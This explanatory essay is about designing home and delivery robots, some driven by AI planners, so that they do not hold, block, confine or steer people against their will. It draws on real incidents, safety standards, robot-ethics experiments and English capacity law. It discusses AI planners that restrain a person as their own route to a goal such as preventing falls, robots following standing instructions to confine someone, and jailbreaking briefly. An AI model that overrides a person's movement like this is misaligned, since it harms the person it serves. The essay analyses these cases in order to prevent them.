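# Designing robots that do not restrain, block or steer people against their will

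## What it means for a robot to coerce someone physically

A robot coerces someone physically when it uses its body to restrict or direct the person's movement against their wishes, whether or not it injures them. Delivery robots, powered wheelchairs, care robots and humanoids can all do this because their bodies take up room and push on things. Engineers have studied robot safety for decades, mostly to prevent collisions and crushing. Preventing coercion overlaps with that work but also raises questions about whose wishes count and how a machine could detect them. These questions have become more practical as AI models choose more of what robots do. Some robots now use language models to turn a spoken request into a list of steps, or vision-language-action models to turn camera images and instructions more or less directly into movements.

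Take an invented household. A woman of 80, sometimes confused, lives with a 60 kg home robot that has wheels and two arms. Her daughter set it up and gave it most of its standing instructions. The robot could restrict the woman's movement in four ways:

- Holding: it grips, clamps or encloses her, or part of her body, so that she cannot move away. It helps her out of an armchair, she changes her mind, and the hand stays closed around her forearm.
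- Blocking: it stands in or closes off the way she wants to go. It parks in the kitchen doorway with the tea tray while she is trying to get out.
- Confinement: it keeps her inside a space or vehicle that she wants to leave. It pulls the front door shut and keeps a hand on the handle. (A driverless taxi whose doors stay locked does the same with its whole body.)
- Steering: it moves her, or a device that carries or supports her, in a direction she did not choose. She leans on her walker and heads for the garden, and the robot, with one hand on the frame, turns it toward the bathroom.

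The forms of physical coercion overlap. A robot parked across the only door of a bathroom both blocks and confines the person inside. Classifying such cases neatly matters less than what the person wants. When a robot helps someone move from bed to chair, its arm around her back is help while she wants it there and a hold once she stops wanting it, even though the arm, the force and the program haven't changed. So measuring the robot alone can't settle whether it is coercing anyone.

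The definition also leaves out motive, which is probably its most debatable feature. *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with disabled residents, officials and company staff about shared bikes, scooters and delivery robots in American cities. Lydia, a wheelchair user in Seattle, described a rider who left a rental bike on the ramp she needed, at eleven at night, and walked off. She reached the adjacent ramp through a part of the street where cars had the green light. Nobody would call that coercion by the bicycle, which raises the question of why a robot that happens to stop in the same spot should be said to coerce her.

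Physical coercion, as defined here, includes a robot blocking someone's way even if no one intended it. The robot's sensors, motors and program put it there and could move it away, so a designer can do something about its position. A narrower definition, limited to intentional restriction, would be closer to ordinary usage, but it would exclude the sidewalk incidents described below, in which robots unintentionally blocked people's way.

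### Threats and bodies

Philosophers mostly use the word "coercion" for threats. On the account associated with Alan Wertheimer, one person coerces another by proposing to make them worse off than they are entitled to be unless they comply, when they have no reasonable alternative. The victim of a threat still acts, as when someone hands their wallet to a mugger. If the mugger ties them to a chair instead, they do not act at all, and it is a little awkward to say their choice was coerced when they had none.

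London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a formal model that helps to see what the two cases have in common. They list coercion among several moral failures of AI systems, next to unjustified paternalism, deception, exploitation and domination. In their model a person's freedom is a set Q of all the ways of living open to her. A function v scores each one by her own values, with a separate score for each thing she cares about, so that one option is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well on every score. M(Q, v) is the set of her best options. An interaction changes Q into some new set Q′, and it is permissible only if

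for every b in M(Q, v) there is some b′ in Q′ such that v(b′) ⪰ v(b).

A robot may take options away from a person, provided that every option she had most reason to choose either remains or has a replacement that is no worse. A threat can fail this test because it turns "leave the house" into "leave the house and suffer for it", and a locked arm can fail it because it removes the option of leaving.

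The test is rather coarse for an engineer because it compares whole ways of living. A robot that stands in a kitchen doorway for twenty seconds would pass it on almost any reading. London and Heidari also use different terms. Their example of bodily interference is a friend who pulls another off the wrong train by the hand, and they treat it as paternalism, which they think some circumstances justify. By the definition used here, the pull is physical coercion until the passenger learns of the mistake and is glad to have been pulled off. "Physical coercion" describes what happened to the passenger's movement and leaves open whether the friend did wrong.

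Robot designers have to deal with threats as well as grips, because a robot's body can threaten people without words. Moe and Andrews (2026), in *Make Room for Robots*, describe a delivery robot rolling toward pedestrians on a Chicago sidewalk with its headlights on. One of them later recalled that "we instinctively got out of its way." The robot redirected people by approaching them, so a log of contact forces would not have recorded it. Similarly, if the robot in the invented household has once closed its arm when the woman tried to stand, she may stay seated the next time it rolls up, and a count of grips would miss that.

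### The robot on Forbes Avenue

The Pittsburgh case of 2019 is worth telling at length, partly because the two sides disagreed about whether anything had happened.

On Monday, October 21, Emily Ackerman, then a fifth-year doctoral student in chemical engineering at the University of Pittsburgh, followed a crowd across Forbes Avenue, a busy four-lane street, in her power wheelchair. She couldn't see much ahead of her. Once in the road, she noticed a knee-high Starship Technologies delivery robot sitting in the curb cut (the short ramp between street and sidewalk) on the far side, and assumed it would move before she got there. In the paper by Bennett and colleagues, which she co-authored, she recounts that it was still there when she arrived, perhaps three inches from the edge, and the walk signal was ending. She considered going all the way back, and in her panic didn't think of another curb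 cut around the corner. Instead she drove up the curb beside the ramp, which jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck halfway. In a 2019 CityLab essay, she writes that the traffic light turned green while she was in the street. The robot still hadn't moved when she looked back from the sidewalk.

She wrote on Twitter that the robot had "trapped" her on the avenue. Less than two hours later, the university announced that it had paused the tests. The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019) reports the company's first full reply, on Tuesday, in which a spokesman apologized, explained that the robots are meant to wait behind the ramp, and blamed a mapping error at that intersection, which the company had since corrected. Late that evening the company issued a second statement, without an apology. According to Moss, in *Food robot testing has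 resumed*, the company had by then reviewed the robot's camera footage and was glad to see that Ackerman had traveled "past the robot without stopping." Testing resumed at noon that Friday, with human supervision reinstated and the robots' maps revised to allow more room at the intersection.

Ackerman took the second statement as a retraction, and it set off a wave of abuse against her. Strangers told her to come back when she was in the hospital. "I always said I got around it," she says in the 2021 paper.

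There is some tension between the company's phrase "without stopping" and her memory of sitting in the road as the light changed, and the footage would presumably settle that. But the company effectively conceded in its first statement that the robot was standing in the wrong place, and it did not retract this in its second, which addressed whether her chair came to a halt. Whether the robot blocked her depends on whether the ramp was open to her, and getting past by a worse and riskier route does not mean that it was.

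The mapping explanation looks incomplete too. Earlier that Monday, Heather Tomko, another wheelchair user at the university, had come across a robot in the middle of a sidewalk elsewhere on campus and could not get past it. Correcting the map of one intersection would not have helped her. Ackerman told The Pitt News that she did not know whether there was anywhere the robots could wait to cross without causing the problem.

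### Four causes

The company found an error in its map, so it fixed the map. The remedy generally depends on the cause, so it helps to separate the ways a robot can end up coercing someone. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists what can go wrong with AI systems that have bodies, including deliberate misuse, misspecified goals, failure to understand the scene, and broken hardware. The list concerns injury, but the same causes can produce restraint, and four are worth distinguishing here.

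In the simplest case, a robot restrains someone because of a fault, such as a failed gripper sensor that leaves the hand shut. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, a 2025 review, describes an analysis of 303 accident reports that found seven recurring patterns, including unexpected activation and errors in sensor signals. The traditional remedies are reliable parts, duplicated sensors, and a mechanism that releases the grip when something breaks.

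None of that helps when the robot works perfectly but someone else has told it to restrict the person. For example, a daughter says, "Don't let Mom go out after dark," and the robot stands in front of the door. Her motive is kind, but other people may have worse ones. Perlo and colleagues point to research on jailbreaking, in which an attacker words a request to get past an AI model's built-in refusals. The remedy in both cases is to have rules about who can instruct the robot and what they can authorize.

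A robot can also restrain someone without being told to, as part of its own plan to protect or help them. Suppose the daughter's instruction is only to prevent falls. Because a woman sitting in an armchair does not fall, a planning program that searches for ways to reduce falls may produce a plan that keeps her there, and a more capable program may find that plan faster. Better parts would not fix this, and neither would stricter rules about who gives orders, because the order was reasonable. The robot needs a restriction on how it may pursue the goal, separate from the goal itself.

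Another cause is that the robot has no representation of the person, or represents her but not her wish to get past. The remedies are better sensing and a sensible default for when sensing fails. Ackerman's description of the robot as "incapable of understanding the consequences of its actions" fits this cause better than a mapping error, although both may well have contributed.

A robot that blocks someone by accident can look as if it is doing so on purpose. In September 2025 Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve Robotics delivery robot repeatedly moved into his path and then braked, so that he ran into it. The Star's *A delivery robot collided with a disabled man on LA street* (2025) quotes him as saying that its movements "seemed really intentional." The company said instead that the robot got in his way because of a system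 that predicts where pedestrians are going so that it can yield to them. It added that the robot had then sensed him nearby and come to a full stop, which is its fail-safe state. If this is right, the robot blocked him even though it had detected him and was programmed to give way, and he ran into it because of a stop that was meant to be safe.

### Force, contact and the layers of control

Most of the vocabulary for such failures comes from industrial robotics. Force is a push or pull, measured in newtons (N). Holding up a one-kilogram bag of sugar takes about 10 N. Torque is the turning effort of a joint, equal to the force multiplied by its distance from the axis. In an invented example, the home robot's elbow produces 20 newton-meters of torque, which gives 50 N at the hand, 0.4 m from the elbow, and 200 N at a point 0.1 m from the elbow. A person's wrist caught in the crook of the robot's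 arm would therefore face four times the force it would face at the hand.

Engineers also distinguish two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the robot bumps a body part, which recoils within a fraction of a second. In quasi-static contact, the robot presses or clamps a body part that cannot move away. Both can start from the same movement. If the 60 kg robot rolls into the woman at half a meter per second (again an illustration), it carries 7.5 joules of energy. In the middle of a room, she may be able to end the contact by stepping back, but if she is against a wall, she cannot, and the wheels keep pushing for as long as the motors run. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, written for robots that work alongside people in factories, sets separate thresholds for transient and quasi-static contact.

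Before building anything, designers carry out a risk assessment. They list what could go wrong, estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. Some of those changes add safety functions, such as a circuit that limits the force of an arm. A safety function is a function of the control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk. The standard ISO 13849 grades how dependable each one has to be, called its required performance level, from a (the least demanding) to e. Functions that guard against more severe harm need a higher level.

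It also matters where in the robot a decision arises. A typical design has three layers:

- The planner, often a language model or a vision-language-action model, chooses what to do, such as "help her sit down."
- The motion controller turns this into torques for each joint and corrects them many times a second.
- The safety system runs separately and is deliberately simple. It watches a few quantities such as speed and force, and if one of them leaves its permitted range it triggers a protective stop, which halts the motion.

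A protective stop does not by itself release anyone. If a robot's arm is around someone when it freezes, the arm stays there. Girma (2020) describes a mild version of this, in which a delivery robot stopped in front of her while she was walking with her guide dog. She hoped that it would identify a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed where it was, which counts as good performance by the standards of collision avoidance.

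### A hold that does not hurt

A robot can meet every requirement on force and still keep someone where she does not want to be. The argument for this is based on mechanics, not on recorded incidents.

Suppose the home robot stands facing the woman's armchair with its hands on the two armrests, its joints locked and its wheels braked. It isn't touching her, so the contact force is zero. She leans forward and pushes against its chest. By Newton's third law, the robot pushes back exactly as hard as she does, so if she can manage only 40 N, she feels 40 N. To slide the braked robot across the floor, she would need about 290 N (60 kg × 9.8 m/s² × an assumed friction coefficient of 0.5). She cannot get out, but nothing hurts, so a force limit based on the onset of pain is never reached. A weaker person would produce an even lower force reading, which would make the hold appear gentler.

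All three layers of control may be working correctly while a robot holds someone against their will. The planner has selected a posture that prevents a fall, the controller is keeping it steady, and the safety system measures zero speed and a small force.

Collision-safe robots tend to be light and weak, but they can still be hard to push aside. A low force limit caps how hard the motors can squeeze or shove, but a locked brake or a stiff gearbox can resist a push far greater than the motor could produce. To know whether the woman can get away, a designer has to compare the robot's resistance with her escape force, which is the force that she in particular can exert from that chair to free herself.

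Research on robot safety mostly treats physical safety and ethics separately, which makes it poorly suited to studying physical coercion. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a scoping review (a survey that maps a field without pooling its results), started from 3,973 records and kept 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025, 50 of them from 2025 alone. Of its four domains, physical safety has the largest share of studies, followed by ethical and social implications, with cybersecurity and safety standards further behind. The review describes the primary aim of physical safety as preventing injury and damage to the surroundings, while its chapter on ethics covers trust, privacy, social relationships and emotion. A robot that painlessly keeps someone in a chair injures nobody and leaks no data, so it is hard to say which group of researchers would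 consider it their subject.

The field's classification of touch has the same difficulty. The review describes a substantial effort to make robots distinguish between types of contact, such as a safe, intentional contact and a hazardous, accidental collision. If a robot's planner deliberately keeps its arm around a woman who wants to stand up, the contact is intentional, so a robot using this distinction could classify it as safe.

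## Deciding which restrictions to prevent and which to permit

"The robot must not coerce anyone" is too vague for an engineer to implement or test, so a design team has to break it down into situations and set a rule for each. The team can naturally start with the risk assessment that makers of personal care robots already carry out. In its guidelines on applying ISO 13482, the safety standard for these robots, ISO (2019) tells manufacturers to include foreseeable misuse in the assessment and to reduce risks first by changing the design, then by adding safeguards, and last by giving the user information.

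To cover physical coercion, the team can start its hazard search by listing everyone the robot can touch or obstruct, instead of starting with the machine's parts. For the home robot, the list includes the woman, her daughter, a visiting nurse, a grandchild, a neighbor with a key, and an ambulance crew. ISO points out that identical robots can pose different risks to different groups of users. That is especially true here, because the nurse could probably push the robot out of a doorway and the woman might not be able to.

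The team then checks each person against every combination of the four forms of coercion (holding, blocking, confinement and steering) and the four causes (a fault, someone's instruction, the robot's own plan, and a failure to perceive the person or her wishes). There are 16 combinations per person, or 96 for six people. Checking them all is tedious, but most can be dismissed in seconds, and some of the rest would not occur to anyone who started from the gripper. For example, the robot could block an ambulance crew it has failed to perceive because it has parked behind the front door to recharge while the woman lies on the kitchen floor.

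Each case that survives gets one of three rules:

- Never. The rule has to state what the robot does instead.
- Briefly. The rule has to give a time limit and state what ends the restriction sooner.
- Only with authority. The rule has to name who can authorize the restriction, for what purpose and until when.

Here is how a design team might decide eight cases for the home robot. The rules and times are illustrative proposals, and another team could reasonably set some of them differently.

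| Situation | Form and cause | Rule | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand clamps her forearm during a transfer because a grip sensor has failed | Holding; fault | Never | Supports her until she is seated, then opens without relying on the sensor |
| She changes her mind halfway out of the armchair | Holding; own plan | Briefly | Lowers her back into the chair and lets go |
| The base stops in the kitchen doorway while she is trying to get out | Blocking; failure to perceive | Briefly | Clears the doorway within 5 seconds, or sooner if she pushes |
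| Her daughter tells it to keep her indoors after dark | Blocking or confinement; instruction | Only with authority | Without authority: mentions the dark, offers to come along, calls the daughter, leaves the door free |
| It puts her walker in another room so that she will not get up and fall | Confinement; own plan | Never | Keeps the walker within her reach |
| It turns her walker toward the bathroom because it is time for a wash | Steering; own plan | Never | Reminds her aloud and goes where she goes |
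| A nurse asks it to hold her arm still for a blood test | Holding; instruction | Only with authority | Without authority: leaves any holding to the nurse |
| She walks toward the open cellar stairs without noticing them | Blocking; own plan | Briefly | Warns her; if she keeps going, stands in front of the stairs until she has noticed them |

The rule lets a robot block a doorway briefly because the robot could not otherwise go through one. But blocking a doorway for 20 seconds thirty times a day adds up to ten minutes, so the rule needs a daily limit as well as a limit for each occasion.

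"Never" doesn't mean that the robot lets go at once, because if its hand opens while the woman is hanging from it, she falls. ISO recommends that manufacturers plan how a robot starts and ends intended contact, and notes that a protective stop is not the only way to reach a safe state when a machine works this close to people. In a transfer, the woman is probably safe once she is seated with nothing holding her, and the robot has to keep moving to get her there.

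A robot that takes away a woman's walker keeps her in her chair about as well as an arm across her lap would. This restriction is easy to miss because the robot never touches her and has no goal of keeping her from the door.

### Why an hour's confinement scores low

Once the team knows what it wants to prevent, it has to decide how reliable each protection must be. ISO 13849-1 expresses this as a required performance level, which the assessor finds by making three choices in a small decision tree called a risk graph. Severity is S1 for a slight, usually reversible injury and S2 for a serious, usually irreversible injury or death. Exposure is F1 if rare or short and F2 if frequent or long. Avoidance is P1 if the person has a realistic chance of escaping the harm and P2 if they have almost none.

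| | F1, P1 | F1, P2 | F2, P1 | F2, P2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | a | b | b | c |
| S2 | c | d | d | e |

Suppose a fault in the home robot shuts the woman in the bathroom for an hour without hurting her. Strictly, the assessor has no injury to grade, but one who wants to record the event anyway will choose S1. The fault is rare (F1) and she can't get out (P2), so the result is b. A fault that is equally rare and equally hard to avoid, but breaks a bone and does lasting damage, is rated d. A painless confinement can't be rated above c on the graph, however long it lasts.

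The ISO guidelines add a similar graph for the earlier decision of whether a risk needs reducing at all. It also grades severity by injury, and it treats a hazard as avoidable if the person can notice it and has time to evade it. A robot that rolls slowly into the only doorway would count as avoidable because the woman can see it coming for several seconds, even though seeing it does not help her leave the room.

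Levels b and d in ISO 13849-1 differ in how often the protection may fail. A function at level b may fail dangerously up to about once in 100,000 hours, and one at level d up to about once in a million. In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 home robots running around the clock, a release function would, in the worst case, fail somewhere about every 10 hours at level b and every 100 hours at level d.

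There are several ways to correct the score, each with a drawback. One is to score the injury that the confinement could lead to. If there is a fire, or if the woman has a stroke while she is shut in, the hour in the bathroom can kill her. That justifies S2 and level d without changing the standard, which makes it the easiest correction to defend to a certifier. But it counts the confinement only as a possible cause of injury, so an hour shut in the bathroom without an emergency is given no weight. Fires are also rare, so an assessor using a graph that includes the likelihood of the event could bring the score back down.

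The team could instead redefine S2 to include a loss of freedom beyond some length of time. This is simple and would give proper weight to the hour of lost freedom, but it changes the meaning of a scale that other people rely on to compare machines. If the time limit is short, nearly every function of a home robot also ends up at performance level d or e, which usually requires duplicate sensors and circuits and makes the robot more expensive.

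A separate scale for restriction avoids that confusion. For example, R1 could be a restriction that lasts under a minute and that the woman can end herself, R2 one that lasts longer or that she needs help to end, and R3 one that lasts over ten minutes or leaves her unable to call for help. The team would treat R3 like S2 and use whichever scale gave the higher level. The hour in the bathroom would then require performance level d. However, nobody has accident statistics for setting the thresholds, so two careful teams could choose different ones, and a certifier need not accept either. The standards do allow the result, because ISO treats the performance levels recommended in ISO 13482 as a guideline, and a manufacturer's own assessment can lead to a higher one.

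Alternatively, the team can take some cases out of the scoring and prohibit them. This suits the "never" rows of the table, where nobody wants to weigh an hour of confinement against convenience. But prohibitions can conflict. When a robot is helping a woman out of an armchair and she is halfway up, it may not be able to obey both "never hold her" and "never drop her", so the team has to decide in advance which one gives way and for how long.

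The most workable approach is probably to prohibit the restrictions in the "never" rows outright and use a separate scale for the others. But if nobody has specified a function that opens the hand or clears the doorway, there is nothing to grade, and a robot whose planner holds the woman on purpose could get excellent scores throughout.

### Blocking as rescue

The table includes the cellar stairs because getting in someone's way can sometimes save them. Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Lab tested this idea in 2014 with e-pucks, wheeled robots small enough to fit on a tabletop. One e-puck was the rescuer, and another played a human and drove toward a hole.

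The rescuer had a simulator, which the team called a consequence engine, containing a model of the robot and its surroundings. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the engine divided the space into a grid of possible moves and simulated each one. It also simulated how everyone else was likely to move, using simple assumptions about where they were heading. It scored each move by how close any human would be to danger, how close the robot would be to danger, and how close the robot would be to its goal.

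*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) explains how the engine used the scores. If all the robot's options were equally safe for the human, it pursued its own goal and avoided collisions. If the simulation showed the human falling into the hole, the robot could choose a move that risked a collision, because a collision is less harmful than a fall. The e-pucks that played the humans also had collision avoidance, so when the rescuer drove into their path, they turned away from it and possibly from the hole.

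With one "human", the robot could carry out the rescue. Dennis and colleagues report that when they added a second, also heading for the hole, the robot saved at least one of them in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, so it saved neither in about 42%. The robot itself never fell in. A robot that rescores its options every few moments can presumably lose time by switching from one person to the other, but the percentages alone don't show that this caused the failures.

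The experiment shows that a simple machine can predict a fall and prevent it by blocking, but it provides less evidence about whether a robot should do this to people. The hole was always a real danger, and the e-puck heading for it never had a reason to go there. The reported figures therefore measure only missed rescues, not how often such a robot would block someone who was in no danger, or who knew about the hole and meant to step over it. The rescue also depended on the "human" swerving away from an approaching robot, and pedestrians in Chicago reacted the same way to a delivery robot that wasn't trying to rescue anyone.

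Vanderelst and Winfield later built a version with humanoid Nao robots, modeled on Asimov's laws of robotics. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes their scenario, in which one of two goal locations is dangerous and the robot has to intervene. This time the engine ran every few seconds and could interrupt the controller's plan. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) stresses that the engine only specified what the robot should not do, and that checking whether the robot's judgments were right would take careful, expensive experiments.

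*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) imagines a shell game in which a robot called Walter points out the correct cup and stops you from picking the wrong one. In the laboratory version, one humanoid robot played the person, another played her assistant, and two large buttons on the floor replaced the cups. The experimenters told the assistant which button was correct and left the "human" to guess. The paper then asks whether being able to build such a robot also means being able to build an unethical one. This is a concern because the system that predicts where a person is going and blocks her works for any choice of "wrong" button. If the daughter's settings mark the front door as the wrong choice, the home robot can block it just as well.

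### The dispute over protective restriction

People who want robots to be able to stop someone for her own good usually begin with emergencies. Hooker (2018) gives a careful version of the argument in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*. You start across a street to catch a bus, unaware that a car is coming. A friend shouts, you don't hear, and the friend pulls you out of the way. On Hooker's account, this does not violate your autonomy, because a decision to act includes conditions. Your plan was to cross to the bus stop if no car was coming, and the pull is consistent with that plan. London and Heidari's example of a passenger pulled off the wrong train is much the same.

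This seems right for the car, and it explains why the rule for the cellar stairs is "briefly" and not "never". If the woman hasn't noticed the stairs, a robot standing in front of them helps her do what she was trying to do. By the same argument, the robot should probably move once she has noticed the stairs and still wants to go down, because blocking her is no longer consistent with her plan.

The decision is harder when she is confused. Suppose she sets out at dusk to fetch her children from school, although they are now in their fifties. If her plan is "fetch the children if they are waiting", Hooker's reasoning might seem to let anyone stop her at the door without violating her autonomy, because the children aren't waiting. But she may also want some air or a change from the living room. Someone else is now deciding what conditions her plan has, and a person who finds the walk inconvenient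 can always find a condition that rules it out. Hooker requires coercion used to prevent unethical behavior to be minimal, so that it prevents nothing else. A similar limit would help here. The robot might tell her that the children are grown up and offer to walk with her, which addresses the mistake and still lets her go out.

People also commonly cite guide dogs to argue for machines that overrule people. Trainers teach the dogs "intelligent disobedience", which means refusing a command to go forward when there is a car or a drop ahead. Handlers depend on this, and few people would call it coercion.

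The comparison supports less than it might seem to. A dog that refuses to lead is declining to act, and a handler who is sure of the ground can let go of the harness and walk on. The dog also judges a danger that is right in front of it, and has no view on whether its handler should go out this evening. And the handler asked for a dog and trained with it, whereas the woman's daughter chose the robot. A robot that refuses to fetch a ladder for her is practicing intelligent disobedience. A robot that takes hold of her when she goes for the ladder herself is doing something else. (Refusal isn't always harmless either. If she is sitting in a powered wheelchair that refuses to move, and can't walk, refusing and confining come to the same thing.)

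Dementia care staff routinely lock doors and redirect people, some of whom would otherwise die or be badly hurt. One of the 2026 cases discussed below concerns BM, a 16-year-old with autism and a severe learning disability, whose restrictions included locked doors and at least three staff at all times. Solicitors Journal's *Re BM (Deprivation of Liberty)* reports that incidents fell sharply after he moved to this setting, and that he came to trust his carers and returned willingly from family visits. A heavily restricted life can therefore be a better one, and a rule against every protective restriction would be hard to defend to the people who look after BM.

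The objections concern consent, dignity and error. The woman may never have agreed to let a machine stop her, and she might refuse if asked on a day when she was thinking clearly. Even a wise restriction turns her from someone who runs her own household into someone who is managed in it. People who work in disability care sometimes speak of the dignity of risk, meaning that when others remove every danger from a person's life, they also remove something most adults would insist on keeping.

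Error is the objection that engineers can quantify. Suppose the woman heads for the front door three times a day, about 1,100 times a year, and two of those trips would end in serious harm. Suppose also that the robot recognizes 95% of the dangerous trips and misjudges 5% of the safe ones as dangerous. In a year it would stop her on about 2 dangerous trips and 55 safe ones, so roughly one stop in thirty would be justified. Even if better sensing cut the false alarms to 0.5% of safe trips, about three stops in four would still be mistakes, because safe trips are so much more common.

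As a rough test, a stop is worth making only if p × H is greater than C, where p is the probability that the stop is justified, H is the harm it would then prevent, and C is the harm of stopping the person. If p is one in thirty, the harm prevented must be more than thirty times as bad as the restraint. C includes the bruises if the person struggles, and the days afterward when they don't try the door at all. When a car is two seconds away, p is close to 1 and the stop is easy to justify. A rule for such emergencies shouldn't be extended to routine evening attempts to leave, when p is much lower.

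### The English law of restraint as a worked standard

Carers have long faced these questions, and in England and Wales the Mental Capacity Act gives them a legal test. The test is definite enough for a robot designer to borrow, although Parliament did not write the Act with machines in mind. A Massachusetts bill does deal with robots that restrain people.

Under section 6 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, someone restrains a person by using or threatening force to make her do something she is resisting, or by restricting her liberty of movement, whether or not she resists. This is broader than physical coercion as defined here, which applies only when the person wishes otherwise. Because the Act's definition includes threats of force, it would seem to cover a carer who had a robot roll at the woman to get her back into her chair.

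The Act protects carers who restrain someone, on certain conditions. 39 Essex Chambers' *Law and Guidance in relation to restraint* explains that section 5 requires the carer to reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity for the specific decision and that the act is in her best interests. Under section 6, the carer must also reasonably believe that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* give the example of pulling someone away from a road, and conclude that a carer must use the minimum restraint and reduce it if the risk diminishes. Care England's *How does the Mental Capacity Act define restraint?* explains that carers have to rely on the common law when they restrain someone to protect other people.

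Now take the daughter's instruction, "keep her indoors after dark", through these conditions.

- Capacity: the woman is sometimes confused, but the question is whether she can make this decision, about this outing, now. Nothing in a standing instruction can answer that.
- Necessity: if a lamp on the path, a warmer coat or the robot's company would prevent the harm, blocking the door isn't necessary.
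- Proportion: a quiet garden path on a mild evening and an icy road at two in the morning call for different responses, and the instruction treats them alike.
- Reduction: if the ice melts, the restriction has to ease. An instruction with no end date does not do that.

The instruction fails mainly because it was given in advance. A reasonable belief has to fit the circumstances in which someone acts, and a daughter who set up the robot in March could not have formed one then about a particular night in November. It is also unclear who counts as the carer when a robot restrains someone, since the robot presumably has no beliefs that a court could judge reasonable. The safest reading is that a person must make the judgment each time, or have made it recently for specific circumstances. If the daughter holds a lasting power of attorney, her valid decisions take priority over what other carers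 might do under section 5, but section 11 of the Act puts similar conditions on restraint by an attorney.

Restrictions that are severe or prolonged enough can amount to a deprivation of liberty under article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and then they need formal authorization. From 2014, English courts followed *Cheshire West*, under which a person who lacked capacity to agree to her living arrangements was deprived of her liberty if she was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. On June 2, 2026, the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled that case in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). Courts must now look at the whole situation, including the type, duration, effects and manner of the restrictions, and no single factor is decisive. The judges also held that someone without legal capacity can give "valid consent" to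 confinement if she understands enough of her situation to know and communicate whether she is happy with it. If there is serious doubt, nobody may infer that she consents.

The Department of Health and Social Care then issued guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), which makes two points directly relevant to a home robot. Restrictions must be greater to count as a deprivation of liberty in a person's own home than elsewhere, and a person can object without words, by trying to leave or pushing a carer away. Authorization for a deprivation of liberty in a private home has to come from a court, rather than through the administrative procedure for hospitals and care homes.

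The cases since June give an idea of where the line falls. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (2026) quotes Judge Tindal, who arranged them on a spectrum in a case about a care home resident known as TW. At one end are people who are happy where they live, and at the other are people who strongly object to a secure placement. Three of them are useful for thinking about robots:

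- Mustafa, a 15-year-old at a special residential school, underwent physical restraint every nine or ten days on average. The judge found no deprivation of liberty, largely because he was generally happy there. Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026) asks whether daily restraint would have changed the result. A robot that made small interventions many times a day would raise that question at once.
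- AR, a man of 25, lived with constant supervision, locked doors and occasional physical redirection. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* reports that the judge found these measures protective and not punitive, and held that AR was not deprived of his liberty.
- TW objected to her placement repeatedly, although mostly to people from outside the home and not to the staff who looked after her. Judge Tindal treated this as an important difference from AR's case. A robot that registered only the protests made to its face would have missed most of hers.

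A manufacturer would be wrong to assume that a robot needs no permission to confine the woman if she seems content. Even if the confinement does not deprive her of her liberty, it can still be restraint under section 6, with its tests of necessity and proportion. The Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* also warns care providers that "valid consent" in the new sense does not count as consent to care and treatment. Solicitors Journal reports that the judge in BM's case would not have found valid consent even though BM was attached to his carers, because consent is more than contentment or compliance.

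It would also be risky design, as critics of the ruling have explained. Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society intervened in the case. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment, they argued that people with mental disabilities may go along with arrangements because they fear what happens if they don't, may mask what they feel, and may change their minds from day to day. They added that calling someone content does not reduce any of the restrictions on her and only removes her access to a court. Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, goes further and argues that the court arguably permitted a violation of Magna Carta's guarantee against detention except by the law of the land. The charities' point about fear also applies to robots, because a woman who stays in her chair because the robot once held her there will look content to any sensor.

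The law is still unsettled. Mondaq's *The Government's AGNI Response* reports that the department planned further guidance for autumn 2026 and that the government had announced no plans for legislation. A designer who needs a stable rule would do better to use section 6, which the ruling did not change, than to rely on the shifting boundary of article 5.

In AR's case, as Weightmans describe it, the judge worried about what would happen to people who no longer had the formal safeguards, and recalled that in *Cheshire West* someone had changed records to play down concerns. He wanted alternative safeguards that gave meaningful protection, and welcomed the appointment of an independent advocate. This suggests that someone outside the household should be able to review the home robot's restrictions, using a record that the daughter can't edit.

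The requirement for the front door might then read as follows, with invented numbers. The robot does not follow standing instructions to stand in front of the door, hold it or lock it. If it detects an immediate danger outside that the woman has not noticed, it warns her aloud and may then block the door for up to 60 seconds. It moves away as soon as the danger passes or she shows that she knows about it. Any longer restriction needs a decision by a named person who has considered her capacity, the likely harm and the less restrictive options for that occasion. The decision expires after 12 hours. The robot records every block, every attempt she makes to get past and every protest she makes to anyone. An advocate from outside the family reviews the record each month.

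## Setting force limits that let a person break free

A robot that clears a doorway "sooner if she pushes" helps the woman only if she can push hard enough to have an effect. The design team must therefore set the greatest force with which the robot may resist her. Robotics already has tables of permitted contact forces, but those limits are meant to prevent pain, and a limit that prevents pain can be far too high for someone trying to get away.

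### Where the pain limits come from

The Association for Advancing Automation's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* says the specification is based on the idea that accidental contact between a robot and a worker "shall not result in pain or injury." Because researchers can't injure volunteers to find out where injury begins, they use the onset of pain as a cautious substitute, which they can measure by pressing on volunteers until it starts to hurt.

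The main study took place at the University of Mainz, for the association of German accident insurers (DGUV). DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* describes tests on 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. The researchers tested 29 points on the body with an algometer, which presses a probe against the skin with steadily increasing force, and recorded the lowest force each person felt as painful. A film on the probe also recorded the peak pressure.

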